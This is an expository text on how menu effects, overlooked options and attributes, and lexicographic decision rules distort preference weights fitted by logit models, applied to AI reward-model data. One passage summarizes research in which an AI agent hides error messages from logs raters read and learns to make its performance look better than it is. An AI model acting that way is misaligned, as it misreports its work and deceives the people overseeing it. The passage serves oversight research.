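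Simonson repeated the test in 1989 with 372 business students, each of whom saw one version of every menu. One choice was between a car with a smoother ride (83 points against 73) and a car with better fuel economy (33 miles per gallon against 24). The decoys were slightly worse copies of one car or the other.

| Third car | Smoother car | More economical car | Log-odds for the smoother car |
|---|---|---|---|
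| None | 39% | 61% | −0.45 |
| Inferior only to the smoother car | 62% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Inferior only to the economical car | 23% | 76% | −1.20 |

The first decoy reversed which car most students preferred. The shift was smaller with beer. A $1.90 beer got 31% of the choices against a better one at $2.80. Its share was 43% when the menu also had a decoy inferior to it, and 19% when the decoy was inferior to the better beer.

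Simonson tested the compromise effect with televisions and other products. When the third set cost $503, 51% of students chose the $350 set and 23% chose the $299 set. When the third set was a poor one at $146, 43% chose the $350 set and 48% chose the $299 set. Across five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was significant in nine of 11 cases.

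Students had rated the importance of each attribute before choosing, so Simonson could control for their stated weights. The menu still mattered in his logit model. Among students who expected their choices to stay private, dominating another option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2, and in a separate model, being in the middle multiplied them by about 1.9. Decoys had a larger effect on students who expected to have to justify their choices to the class. This fits Simonson's idea that unsure choosers look for reasons, since "it is clearly better than that one" is a reason that doesn't depend on anybody's taste.

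### How robust the effects are

In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect appears only when experimenters describe options with numbers. They found no effect when they showed people pictures of an apple and an orange with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy, or when they used real brands, such as Tropicana orange juice against milk with a store-brand juice as the decoy. Other researchers got similar results with named dishes and film titles. Huber, Payne and Puto published a reply the same year. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, by Liu and Trueblood, cites that reply for the view that people rely less on comparing options with one another when they already have preferences.

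The largest recent test is a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people, of whom 1,996 chose among three versions of products such as paper towels and laptops. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, how the table was laid out, and the order of the options. The attraction effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. Excluding choices of the decoy, people picked the option it favored 60% of the time. The decoy favored each option about equally often, so without an effect this figure would have been 50%. People picked the decoy in about 6% of choices, and with those included, the favored option still had about 57% of all choices, which violates regularity.

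The size of the effect varied. It was 62% with numbers and 58% with bars. It was 66% when the decoy came first, then the favored option, then the rival, but only about 56% when the rival stood between the other two. It was weaker for the three products with new attribute values than for the two that Hasan and colleagues took unchanged from an earlier study with strong effects. These results are good evidence that the effect does not need numerals, but weaker evidence about fruit and films, because a bar graph still shows each attribute as an exact quantity.

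Decoy and compromise effects also depend on the units used to describe the options. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, analyzed data from 954 people in two experiments. In the first, some people saw laptops with processor speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes, while others saw the same attributes as ratings out of 10. With different units, people chose the option favored by an attraction decoy over its rival 68% of the time, and the option favored by a compromise decoy 65% of the time. With ratings on a common scale, the figures were 53% and 48%, neither clearly different from 50%.

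The second experiment tested whether the ratings themselves were responsible. About half of the people now saw overall scores from two reviewers instead of speed and memory. When the first reviewer's scores ran from 1.8 to 5.2 and the second's from 2 to 36, both effects appeared, at 61% for attraction and 56% for compromise. When the scores were percentages, the effects disappeared. The results were similar for the people who saw speed and memory. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a common scale encourages people to compare one option's speed with another's memory, which cancels the advantage the decoy creates. They acknowledge that people may also just add up the two numbers. But a common scale doesn't always remove the attraction effect. In the registered report, the new products all had ratings out of 10, and the attraction effect was still 58%.

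The attraction effect also occurs when people choose for real money, though its size varies. Castillo had 207 people choose between gambles, one of which they played for cash. The share who switched towards the gamble the decoy favored exceeded the share who switched the other way by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 24.1 in a similar 1999 experiment that also paid real money but had lower stakes. He classified almost half of his participants as consistent, meaning that they nearly always chose the same gamble whichever decoy was present. A decoy may therefore shift a pooled weight substantially while leaving many individuals' weights unchanged.

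### When people learn what they like

If decoys work only on people who have no settled preferences, experience should protect people from them. Liu and Trueblood tested this with online workers who chose between small counting jobs, such as counting shapes in four pictures of 12 objects, three of 16 or two of 24. In some rounds the workers had to do the job they picked.

Experience formed preferences. Among workers who began with hypothetical choices, 51% chose the longer, easier job from a pair, but 34% did after they had to do the jobs. Workers who did the jobs first kept their preference for short, hard jobs when the choices became hypothetical.

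The menu still affected choices, but in the opposite direction to usual. Once workers had experience, they chose the longer job 16% of the time when a third job made it the middle option and 32% of the time when the third job made its rival the middle option. For the shorter job, the shares were 21% and 56%. Attraction decoys also slightly favored the rival on average, although the usual effect appeared in slower decisions. A second experiment produced the same pattern with a different display. A third used hypothetical products and gambles, without any experience, and again showed a reversed compromise effect and no average attraction effect, so experience can't have caused the reversal.

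These results are weaker evidence for menu-dependent preferences than they seem. All four shares are below the 34% and 66% that the same jobs got when offered as a pair, so regularity holds. A worker who always wants the fewest pictures will switch from the shorter job to an even shorter one when it is offered. Fixed tastes that differ between workers could therefore produce much of the reversed compromise effect, as in the similarity effect. Liu and Trueblood favor another explanation, that people learn from experience how much each attribute matters to them but still compare options with one another as before. In their simulations, a model with fixed, unequal attribute weights still produced both effects, and whether the effects were in the usual or reversed direction depended on how sensitive the model was to advantages and disadvantages.

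### Does the decoy change the weights in the mind?

When a decoy changes the fitted weights, people may or may not have changed how much they care about the attributes. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. In the worked example, suppose that each weight is really 1. The odds of 60:38 would follow from any of these changes:

- The decoy makes people care less about price, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.54 (weight change).
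- People care about price as before, but A's price no longer looks so bad next to the decoy's, and its disadvantage of one unit feels like 0.54 units (value shift).
- Weights and perceived prices stay the same, and A gains a bonus of 0.46 for being visibly better than something else (added value).

The fitted weights would describe a real change in what people care about only if the menu changed how much weight people give each attribute, and even then the change would last only while they were choosing from that menu.

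Castillo designed his experiment to test the weight-change account, which in its usual version says that an attribute counts for less when its range on the menu widens. Suppose people choose between a 75% chance of £7.50 and a 50% chance of £14. Adding a decoy with a 55% chance of £1, which is inferior only to the first gamble, doubles the range of prizes from £6.50 to £13. If the wider range makes people care less about money, more of them should choose the first gamble. Lowering the decoy's chance of winning to 50% makes it inferior to both gambles but leaves the range of prizes at £13. The decoy should then work just as well under the weight-change account, but it should stop working under the added-value account because it no longer favours one gamble over the other.

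Neither prediction held. Decoys that doubled the range were no more effective than ordinary ones. Decoys inferior to both gambles had either no effect or the opposite of the usual one, by up to 9.1 points, as if people cared more about an attribute whose range had grown. So weights may well respond to the menu, but in a direction that works against the attraction effect. The result also counts against one kind of value shift, in which people judge each attribute against the worst level on offer, since that model also predicts the same effect whether the decoy is inferior to one gamble or both. Added value explains the results best of the three. Castillo found that 68 of the 207 participants behaved as it predicts, responding to decoys inferior to one gamble but not to decoys inferior to both.

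Simonson's recordings of 21 graduate students thinking aloud also favor added value. One student had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 and its variety 4, and at first picked the nearest shop. The student then noticed that a second, more distant shop had more items than a third and was half a mile closer, and switched to the second. An analyst would infer from this choice that the student valued variety over distance. When students chose a dominating option without first declaring one attribute more important, only 39% of their choices agreed with their earlier importance ratings, compared with over 80% of the other choices. If these students chose an option because it dominated another on the menu, the disagreement is poor evidence that they had misjudged their own weights.

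*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, October 2026) shows theoretically that fitted weights can change while the underlying weights stay fixed. It analyzes a rule under which people score each option by its rank on each attribute. The worst option on the menu on an attribute gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. The rule multiplies these points by the attention the person gives to the attribute, averages over attributes, and divides by the total number of points available on one attribute.

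Suppose a person's attention is 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for price, and that A is better on quality and B on price. When only these two are offered, the rule gives A a probability of (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9)/6 = 0.35 and B a probability of 0.40. The person chooses nothing the rest of the time. If a decoy is added that is worse than A on both attributes but better than B on quality, A's probability becomes (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9)/12 = 0.30 and B's becomes 0.275. A is now more likely to be chosen than B because the decoy ranks between them on quality, although attention has not changed.

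This example differs somewhat from the effect that Huber, Payne and Puto found. A's own probability has fallen, and under the formula it falls in this setup whatever the attention weights, so the example breaks independence but not regularity. The rule can break regularity in some other cases. The decoy also gets 17.5%, far more than decoys get in most experiments.

Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that the rule cannot make the middle option the most popular of three, which is how they define the compromise effect. An option that ranks second on both attributes would beat one extreme only if price got more attention than quality, and the other only if quality got more. Under Simonson's looser definition, in which the middle option only has to gain on its existing rival, the rule can produce a small effect in one direction. Even so, a single mechanism with fixed weights doesn't seem able to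 explain both the decoy and compromise effects at full strength.

### Models in which utility depends on the menu

If options affect one another's appeal, an analyst can build this into the model. McFadden's universal logit keeps the logit formula but lets an option's utility vary from menu to menu. It can fit any pattern of choice, because the analyst can set an option's utility in each menu equal to the logarithm of its share there. Because it is so flexible, the model predicts nothing about unobserved menus unless the analyst adds further restrictions.

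Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network that models an option's utility as a base term, plus a term for each other option on the menu, plus a term for each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy that makes A more attractive appears as a positive term for the decoy's effect on A, and a compromise effect appears as a positive term for the joint effect of two extremes on the option between them. Each layer of the network adds interactions that involve one more option, so an analyst can limit the complexity of the interactions by limiting the number of layers. They report that the model predicts choices at least as well as the best existing models and makes it easier to see which interactions matter.

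Choices alone cannot reveal the base term, even if the analyst treats it as the true utility and the other terms as distortion by the menu. The base term is an option's utility when nothing else is on offer, and people who have only one option choose it whatever its utility. From choices between A and B, the analyst learns only the difference between their total utilities. In the worked example this difference is zero, which could mean that the base terms are equal, or that A's base term is higher and the presence of B lowers A's utility enough to cancel the advantage. The choices also cannot show whether the decoy raised A's utility by 0.46 or lowered B's by 0.46. Analysts can settle such questions by convention, for example by ruling out interactions above a certain order, but the resulting "true" weights depend on the convention.

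The same goes for choosing a menu to count as neutral. Because the example is symmetrical, the gap between the weights for quality and price is 0 both in the pair and on average over the two decoys. With Simonson's cars, the log-odds for the smoother car are −0.45 in the pair but −0.28 on average over the two decoys. A forecaster can use the menu that buyers will face. Someone who wants to know what the students value needs a reason to prefer one menu over another, and can't get it from their choices.

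### Comparisons between two answers

Most reward models learn from choices between two AI answers. A decoy has to be inferior to one option but not to another, so a pair can't contain one. Pairwise data is therefore free of attraction and compromise effects among the options shown. But using pairs doesn't guarantee that an answer has the same utility whatever it is compared with, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Developers can test that assumption by checking whether the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. A third option can also influence a pairwise comparison in three ways.

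One way decoy effects could enter AI training data is through rankings. Some developers have annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, then split the ranking into pairs for training. If the list included a poor copy of answer A, the copy may have helped A beat B, but the training data will record only that A beat B. The evidence for such an effect comes from people choosing one of three products, not ranking AI answers. Annotators also have to read the answers to judge their quality, which makes the task more like choosing between the fruit in Frederick, Lee and Baskin's study than comparing numbers in a table. The effect may therefore be small, particularly if annotators don't notice that one answer is worse than another in every respect.

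Other answers on the screen could also affect an annotator's choice, even if the annotator can't choose them. Simonson offered students two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% risk, and described a third that was unavailable. When the unavailable battery made the 12-hour one the middle option, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When it made the 14-hour one the middle option, 40% did. The students chose between the same two batteries in both cases, so the record would look like ordinary pairwise data, but the log-odds of choosing the 12-hour battery differed by about 1.1. An interface that leaves an earlier draft or a rejected answer in view might influence annotators similarly.

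Finally, annotators may carry something over from earlier comparisons. In 1992, Simonson and Amos Tversky described a background-contrast effect, in which people judge a trade-off partly by the trade-offs they have recently seen. Someone who has just judged several pairs in which one more correct fact added 500 words may think a fact that adds only 200 is a good trade. To guard against carry-over, Hasan and colleagues put ten questions about US state capitals between their two blocks of choices. Castillo's participants drifted towards the safer gambles as his experiment went on, but he thinks they probably became more averse to risk, so this is not clear evidence of contrast. Developers can shuffle the comparisons so that no pair always follows the same one, but the batch as a whole would still influence annotators. If extra facts added a lot of words in most of the pairs, annotators would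 judge every pair against that background.

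## Options and attributes the chooser did not consider

A decoy affects choices because people notice it, but options and attributes that people fail to notice also distort inferred weights. The logit formula compares the chosen option with every other option the analyst counts, on every attribute the analyst records, whether or not the chooser noticed them.

Suppose an AI system writes two answers of equal length, and answer X has one more correct fact than answer Y. A reader who values facts might still end up with Y for any of these reasons:

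- X was unavailable. It failed to load, so the reader saw only Y.
- X was available, but the reader didn't consider it, because it was behind a second tab that they never opened.
- The reader considered both answers but didn't check the facts.

In each case the analyst records a choice of Y over X and gives facts a lower weight. The remedies differ, because telling readers about the second tab doesn't help those whose second answer failed to load, and opening both tabs doesn't help those who never check facts. Economists call the options on offer the choice set and the options a person considers the consideration set. Some people drop options on purpose, such as every answer above a certain length, but then the omission reflects something they want.

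### When most people miss the better option

Suppose every reader would prefer X, but only 30% open the second tab. X then gets 30% of the choices. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered both answers calculates

V(X) − V(Y) = ln(30/70) = −0.85

and so scores X 0.85 below Y. The answers differ only in the extra fact, so the analyst would infer that readers dislike facts. If the developer redesigned the page and 60% of readers opened the tab, the score would rise to ln(60/40), or 0.41, and it would look as if readers had come to like facts.

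Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* that when a logit model includes options a person wasn't choosing from, its estimates don't settle on the true values, however large the sample. Researchers run this risk whenever they assume all consumers have the same choice set, such as every product above a certain market share.

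### Splitting a choice into two stages

The standard repair goes back to Charles Manski, who in 1977 proposed treating the choice set as something the analyst doesn't observe. A person first ends up with some set of options, C, and then chooses from it. The probability of choosing X is a sum over all the sets that contain X:

P(X) = sum over C of [probability that the person's set is C] × [probability of choosing X from C]

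In the tab example, 30% of readers have the set {X, Y} and always choose X from it, while 70% have only {Y}. The sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Unfortunately, many other combinations give the same share:

| Readers who consider X | Share of them who choose X | Implied V(X) − V(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | no upper limit |
| 40% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

The share of readers who choose X can't by itself show whether readers like X, because some may not have considered it. The number of possible sets of considered options grows quickly, from 3 with two options to 31 with five and 1,023 with ten. To separate consideration from preference, an analyst needs more variation in the data or additional assumptions.

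Changing the menu can reveal which option people prefer. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti assume that a person considers each option with its own fixed probability and then picks the best of those considered. Suppose readers prefer answer X to answer Y, but consider X with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.8, and read nothing if they consider neither. When both are on offer, X gets 30% and Y gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Removing X raises Y to 80%, but removing Y leaves X at 30%, because everyone who considered X was already choosing it. This asymmetry shows that readers prefer X, although they choose Y almost twice as often when both are on offer.

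Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, estimate how likely people are to consider each option from the size of asymmetries in how demand responds to prices and other characteristics. In standard models where people consider every option, a rise in A's price affects demand for B exactly as much as the same rise in B's price affects demand for A. The two effects can differ if a price also influences whether people pay attention. In a lab experiment, they recovered both preferences and consideration probabilities from choices alone.

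### Insurance and breakfast cereal

People can seem less cautious than they are when they overlook options. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, studied 7,736 American households choosing a deductible for car collision insurance, which is the part of each claim that the household pays itself. A lower deductible means a higher premium, so economists infer how much a household dislikes risk from how much it pays to lower its deductible.

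Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 cost as much as lowering it from $200 to $100. For nearly every household, anyone willing to pay for the first $50 of extra cover should have been willing to pay the same amount for the next $100, so $200 was never the best choice. Yet households chose it roughly as often as the $100 and $250 deductibles combined. A logit model that assumes households considered every deductible can't produce this pattern, even if it lets risk aversion vary. The pattern makes sense if some households considered the $200 deductible but not the ones on either side.

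Barseghyan and colleagues gave each deductible its own probability of being considered by a household. To separate attention from risk aversion, they relied on large differences in premiums, which in their model affect how households rank the deductibles but not which ones they consider. They estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and 92% considered the $500 one, but that far fewer considered the lower ones. If households had considered every deductible, $250 would have been the best choice for more of them than any other.

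When Barseghyan and colleagues instead assumed that households considered nearly everything, estimated average risk aversion fell by 32%. A household would pay $431 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 at the higher estimate, and $300 at the lower one. Both estimates came from the same choices, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about what households considered.

The result of the correction depends on its assumptions. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, also analyzed collision deductibles but imposed only mild restrictions on how households' choice sets form. They found that more than three in four households must have had limited choice sets, but that low risk aversion could explain the data. Both studies found that households overlook deductibles, but they reached quite different conclusions about how much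 households dislike risk.

For everyday purchases, repeated choices can help show which options a household considered. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, reason that if a household chooses from the same set on several shopping trips, they can infer the set from the brands it buys. With three trips, they can estimate how common each set is and how people choose from it, provided there aren't too many sets. They applied this to 47,509 American households buying breakfast cereal, with brands grouped into five. About 40% of households seemed to choose among all five, and about 16% seemed to consider only one. About 58% considered Quaker, compared with about 80% for each of the others.

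These differences greatly affected the estimated response to price. In the largest market, a model in which everyone considers every brand implied that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would cut its sales by 2.4%. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for hidden choice sets, the estimate fell to 0.7%. The estimate for General Mills fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, and the estimate for the group of smaller brands barely changed. A company that assumed that everyone considers every brand would overestimate how many customers it would lose by raising the price of Quaker cereal.

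However, the method assumes that once the choice set and the market are fixed, a household's tastes vary independently from trip to trip. A household that buys General Mills three times because it likes General Mills best every week may therefore look like one that considers nothing else. The method also can't distinguish a household that overlooked Quaker from one whose local shop didn't stock it. This distinction may not matter for predicting sales, but it matters for deciding whether better information would help the household.

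### Varying attention on purpose

Experiments can avoid some of this ambiguity. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) had 2,135 people choose among options that they could understand only by solving a small mental task. Each person faced the same set of options at three levels of difficulty. People could also take a default that was worse than the other options but required no effort.

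A model in which people considered everything described the choices well at the hardest and easiest levels of the task. But it implied different preferences at each, although only the difficulty had changed. A two-stage model could explain the choices at every level with the same preferences and different attention. By its estimates, at the hardest level up to 24% of people made a worse choice than they could have because they hadn't considered everything, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

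### When people overlook an attribute

People can also consider every option but miss something about it. Suppose a reader's weight on a correct fact is b = 2 when they check the facts, but they do so in only 40% of comparisons. When they check, they pick the answer with the extra fact 88% of the time. When they don't, they split evenly. The overall share is

0.4 × 88.1% + 0.6 × 50% = 65.2%

and the fitted weight is ln(65.2/34.8), or about 0.63. The reader seems to care less than a third as much about facts as they do when they check them.

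The fitted weight also depends on the size of the differences in the data. With two extra facts, the share rises only to 69%, which gives a weight of 0.41 per fact. The share can't exceed 70% however many facts the analyst adds, because the reader ignores them in 60% of comparisons and picks the better answer in only half of those. A share that levels off well below 100% is therefore a warning sign, but the analyst will miss it if the data contain only small differences.

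Taking the ratio of two weights cancels out noise that affects both attributes equally, but it doesn't correct for an attribute the reader sometimes overlooks. Suppose a reader always notices length, with a weight of 0.5 for 100 fewer words, but only sometimes checks the facts. When they do check, they would accept 400 extra words for one more fact. An analyst who varies one attribute at a time would infer that a fact is worth only 126 words. If the reader said that a fact matters four times as much as 100 words, they would be right about their own trade-off, but the analyst would attribute the mismatch to poor self-knowledge.

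An analyst can more easily tell whether someone overlooked an attribute or doesn't care about it when the attribute's true weight is known. Sales tax is a good example, since a dollar of tax costs a shopper exactly as much as a dollar on the price tag.

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment at a supermarket in Northern California. As in most American shops, the shelf price left out sales tax, which the cashier added at the register. For three weeks in 2006, they put extra tags under the price tags of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. The amount shoppers had to pay didn't change. They compared sales of the tagged products with sales of other toiletries in the same aisle and with sales in two similar stores nearby.

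Weekly sales of the tagged products fell by 2.2 units per category relative to the comparison groups, from a base of 29, or 7.6%. The team estimated that a 1% price rise cut demand for these products by 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have cut it by about 11.7%. If shoppers had already taken the tax fully into account, the tags would have had no effect. If they had ignored it completely, the tags would have cut sales by the full 11.7%. The weight on the hidden tax, relative to the posted price, was therefore

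1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35

An analyst who looked only at how shoppers responded to sales tax would conclude that a dollar mattered to them about a third as much as it really did.

Ignorance of the tax doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a survey, the typical grocery shopper knew whether or not seven of eight products were taxed. The 750 new tags could themselves have put some people off the aisle, though. When Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis on thousands of randomly chosen sets of products and weeks with no new tags, about 7% showed a fall in log sales at least as large as the one with tags, so the evidence is weaker than their main test suggested. But they found a similar gap in beer consumption across American states from 1970 to 2003. Taxes that raised the price by 1% cut consumption by 0.87% when included in the posted price, but by only 0.20% when added at the register.

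The weight on a hidden attribute isn't constant either. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018) had 2,998 Americans shop online for household products with real money. On average, shoppers reacted to ordinary sales tax as if it were 25% of its true size, and to a tripled tax as if it were just under 50%, so the amount they took into account rose almost sixfold. The larger tax raised the fitted weight per unit because people paid more attention when more was at stake, whereas in the fact-checking example, where attention is fixed, larger differences lower it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones also found that attention varied widely between people, so the average weight may describe few of them.

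### Asking people what they ignored

Another approach is to ask respondents which attributes they ignored. Many researchers who run choice surveys do this afterwards, and the field's term for ignoring an attribute is attribute non-attendance. The analyst can then set each respondent's weights to zero for the attributes they reported ignoring.

In *Dealing with Ignored Attributes in Choice Experiments on Valuation of Sweden's Environmental Quality Objectives* (2010), Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi asked Swedes to choose between environmental policies with different costs and then to say whether they had ignored any of the attributes. The choices suggested that many who claimed to have ignored an attribute had given it some weight, though less than other people did. Perhaps "I ignored it" sometimes means "it didn't matter much to me", in which case setting the weight to zero would replace one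 error with another. Such answers still help to identify whose choices an attribute affected least.

### What limited consideration leaves intact

For some purposes, economists don't need to know whether people considered every option. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, shows that the usual formula for how much people gain from a price cut remains correct even if they didn't. Suppose 30% of people buy X and its price falls by one cent. The buyers save a cent each, so the average gain is 0.3 cents per person. People who rejected X and people who never considered it both gain nothing, so the analyst doesn't need to tell them apart. For a larger cut, the analyst adds up the shares of people who buy X at each price along the way.

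The formula requires that prices don't affect which products people consider. It fails, for instance, if a discount makes people notice a product they had overlooked. But it allows consideration to depend on people's tastes in any way.

Allen also shows that if the analyst lets the noise take any shape and prices vary only within limits, a model with full consideration can explain any choices that this kind of limited consideration can. The same utility functions fit the data either way, so an analyst may get the weight on price right while being wrong about attention. This result doesn't cover the logit model, which fixes the shape of the noise in advance. It also doesn't help in the tab example, because the answer with the extra fact was always the one behind the tab, so the effect of the fact can't be separated from the effect of the tab.

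If a campaign gets everyone to consider X, and X's share of choices has never come close to 100%, then in Allen's model the average gain could be anything from zero to infinity. People who never considered X may dislike it, like it slightly more than what they chose, or like it far more, and their choices don't show which. The reason they didn't choose it also matters. If people didn't buy a bag of peanuts because they were allergic or the shop had run out, drawing attention to it would achieve nothing. To get a finite answer, analysts have to add an assumption, such as that attention is unrelated to taste, or find something that affects only attention, such as advertising.

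### Learning from people who see only part of the picture

AI researchers have run into both problems. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied robots that use a person's demonstrations or corrections to infer what that person wants. For the robot to interpret a demonstration, its designers must assume what else the person could have done. Some wrong assumptions did no harm on average, but others led the robot to infer the opposite of what it should have, much as the analyst in the tab example infers that readers dislike facts.

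A rater comparing two AI answers usually sees both, so they are unlikely to overlook an option. Overlooked attributes are a bigger risk. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines an extreme case, in which raters see only part of what an AI system did. For example, an AI agent installing software might hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. The rater may care a great deal about errors, but their choices will put no weight on errors they can't see.

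An AI system trained on ratings changes in response to what raters miss, unlike a sales tax, which stays the same however few shoppers notice it. Lang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, training leads the system to make its performance look better than it is, or to sacrifice real performance to make a good impression. They also showed that developers who know what raters saw, and what raters believed about the rest, can sometimes work out what the raters value. In other cases, different sets of values fit the ratings equally well.

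Later work has tried both to correct for what raters miss and to show them more. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what raters believe happened and interpreting their feedback in that light. This approach remains largely theoretical and requires a good account of those beliefs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has raters judge an AI system's advice only after they see a simulation of what happens to a person who follows it. In tests that included shopping advice and restaurant recommendations, this produced more helpful systems than ordinary feedback did. Because raters see the missing information before they choose, developers have less to correct afterwards.

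## Choices made without trade-offs

A reader who opens both tabs and checks every fact may still refuse to trade one attribute for another. Under a noncompensatory rule, no gain on one attribute can make up for a shortfall on another, so this reader would not accept a missing fact in exchange for a shorter text. A logit model fitted to the reader's choices will still produce a trade-off ratio between length and missing facts.

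### Four rules and three answers

Suppose a reader has three AI answers to choose from, each with two strengths and one weakness.

| Answer | Correct | Cites sources | Under 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |

A lexicographic rule works like alphabetical order. The reader ranks the attributes, compares the answers on the top one, and moves to the next only to break a tie. If correctness comes first, sources second and length third, the reader rules out C on correctness. A and B tie on correctness, so the reader chooses B for its sources without considering length.

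Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a rule that involves chance. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks. The person picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. The person ignores aspects that all the remaining options share. Suppose the weights are 4 for correctness, 2 for sources and 1 for length. The reader starts with correctness 4/7 of the time, which leaves A and B, and then picks sources over length 2/3 of the time, which leaves B. Starting with sources (2/7) and then picking correctness over length (4/5) also leaves B. Together these paths give B a 61% chance of being chosen, compared with 29% for A and 10% for C.

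Someone who uses conjunctive cutoffs sets a minimum standard for each of several attributes and rejects any option that fails one. A reader who insists on a correct answer of under 300 words is left with A. If several answers had passed, the reader would need another rule to choose among them, and if none had, the reader might not read any.

Take-the-best looks like the lexicographic rule, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, designed it for guessing facts, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. Otherwise they go through clues from most to least reliable and stop at the first one that favors one city. Our reader might use it to guess which of two answers an expert would rate higher. Correctness doesn't decide between A and B but sources do, so the guess is B. For B and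 C, the reader stops at correctness. The order of the clues reflects what the reader believes about experts, not what the reader wants.

### A perfect fit with arbitrary weights

With three yes-or-no attributes there are eight possible answers and 28 pairs of different answers. A linear model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for correctness, sources and brevity predicts the lexicographic reader's choice in all 28, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 also predict all 28, but they make correctness worth a hundred times as much as brevity instead of four times. The choices show only that correctness outweighs the other two attributes together and that sources outweigh brevity, not by how much.

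The 28 choices don't show that the reader refuses to trade attributes off, either, because a reader who trades them off at 4 to 2 to 1 would make the same choices. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) point out in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* that an additive model becomes lexicographic whenever each weight is half the one before. With 16 features, the largest weight must then be 32,768 times the smallest, which they say would severely strain any method that resembles regression.

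A logit model has a further problem with such a reader, because the estimated size of a weight depends on how often people choose against it. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between a correct answer and an incorrect one that is otherwise the same, the correct answer wins all 100. The log probability of this record is −31.3 with a coefficient of 1, −4.9 with 3, −0.7 with 5 and −0.005 with 10. A larger coefficient always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit.

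Analysts usually deal with this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. If the data contain each of the 28 pairs once, a very weak penalty on the squared coefficients gives estimates close to a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. This ratio comes from the penalty and the list of pairs, and doesn't measure the reader's trade-off. Every reader with the same ranking would get the same ratio, however much they would give up for a correct answer.

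Real people make mistakes, which keeps the coefficients finite but doesn't make them more meaningful. Take a reader who looks at correctness first and sources second, and who slips in 5% of comparisons. When the two answers differ in correctness, suppose that the correct one has the sources half of the time and the incorrect one has them the other half. The fitted weights then depend on how many of the pairs tie on correctness:

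| Pairs that tie on correctness | b for correctness | b for sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.17 | 0.74 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 4.43 | 2.21 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 2.83 | 1.8 |

The reader, the rule and the error rate are the same in every row. Sources affect the choice only when answers tie on correctness, so the more ties the analyst's design produces, the more the reader seems to care about sources. The hit rate (the share of choices a model predicts correctly) doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 95% for all three sets of weights, the highest any model could reach with this reader.

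The order in which a person considers attributes can differ greatly from how much each one influences their choices, as in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's example of comparing cities. The most reliable clue in their list is whether a city is the national capital, which is right every time it applies. Because only one city can be the capital, this clue separates just 2% of pairs. Whether a city has a university is right only 71% of the time, but it separates 51% of pairs. A person who follows take-the-best always checks the capital clue first, but clues further down the list decide nearly all of their answers.

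### When a linear model fails visibly

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, tested how logit models perform when people eliminate options instead of making trade-offs. They varied the number of apartments people chose from, since people tend to eliminate more and trade off less when there are many options. They fitted logit models to the choices and also analyzed what people said while choosing. The coefficients changed with the number of apartments as they had predicted for people switching decision rules. They had also expected the model to predict less accurately, but the data didn't support this. A logit model can therefore keep predicting well even when its weights change with the number of options.

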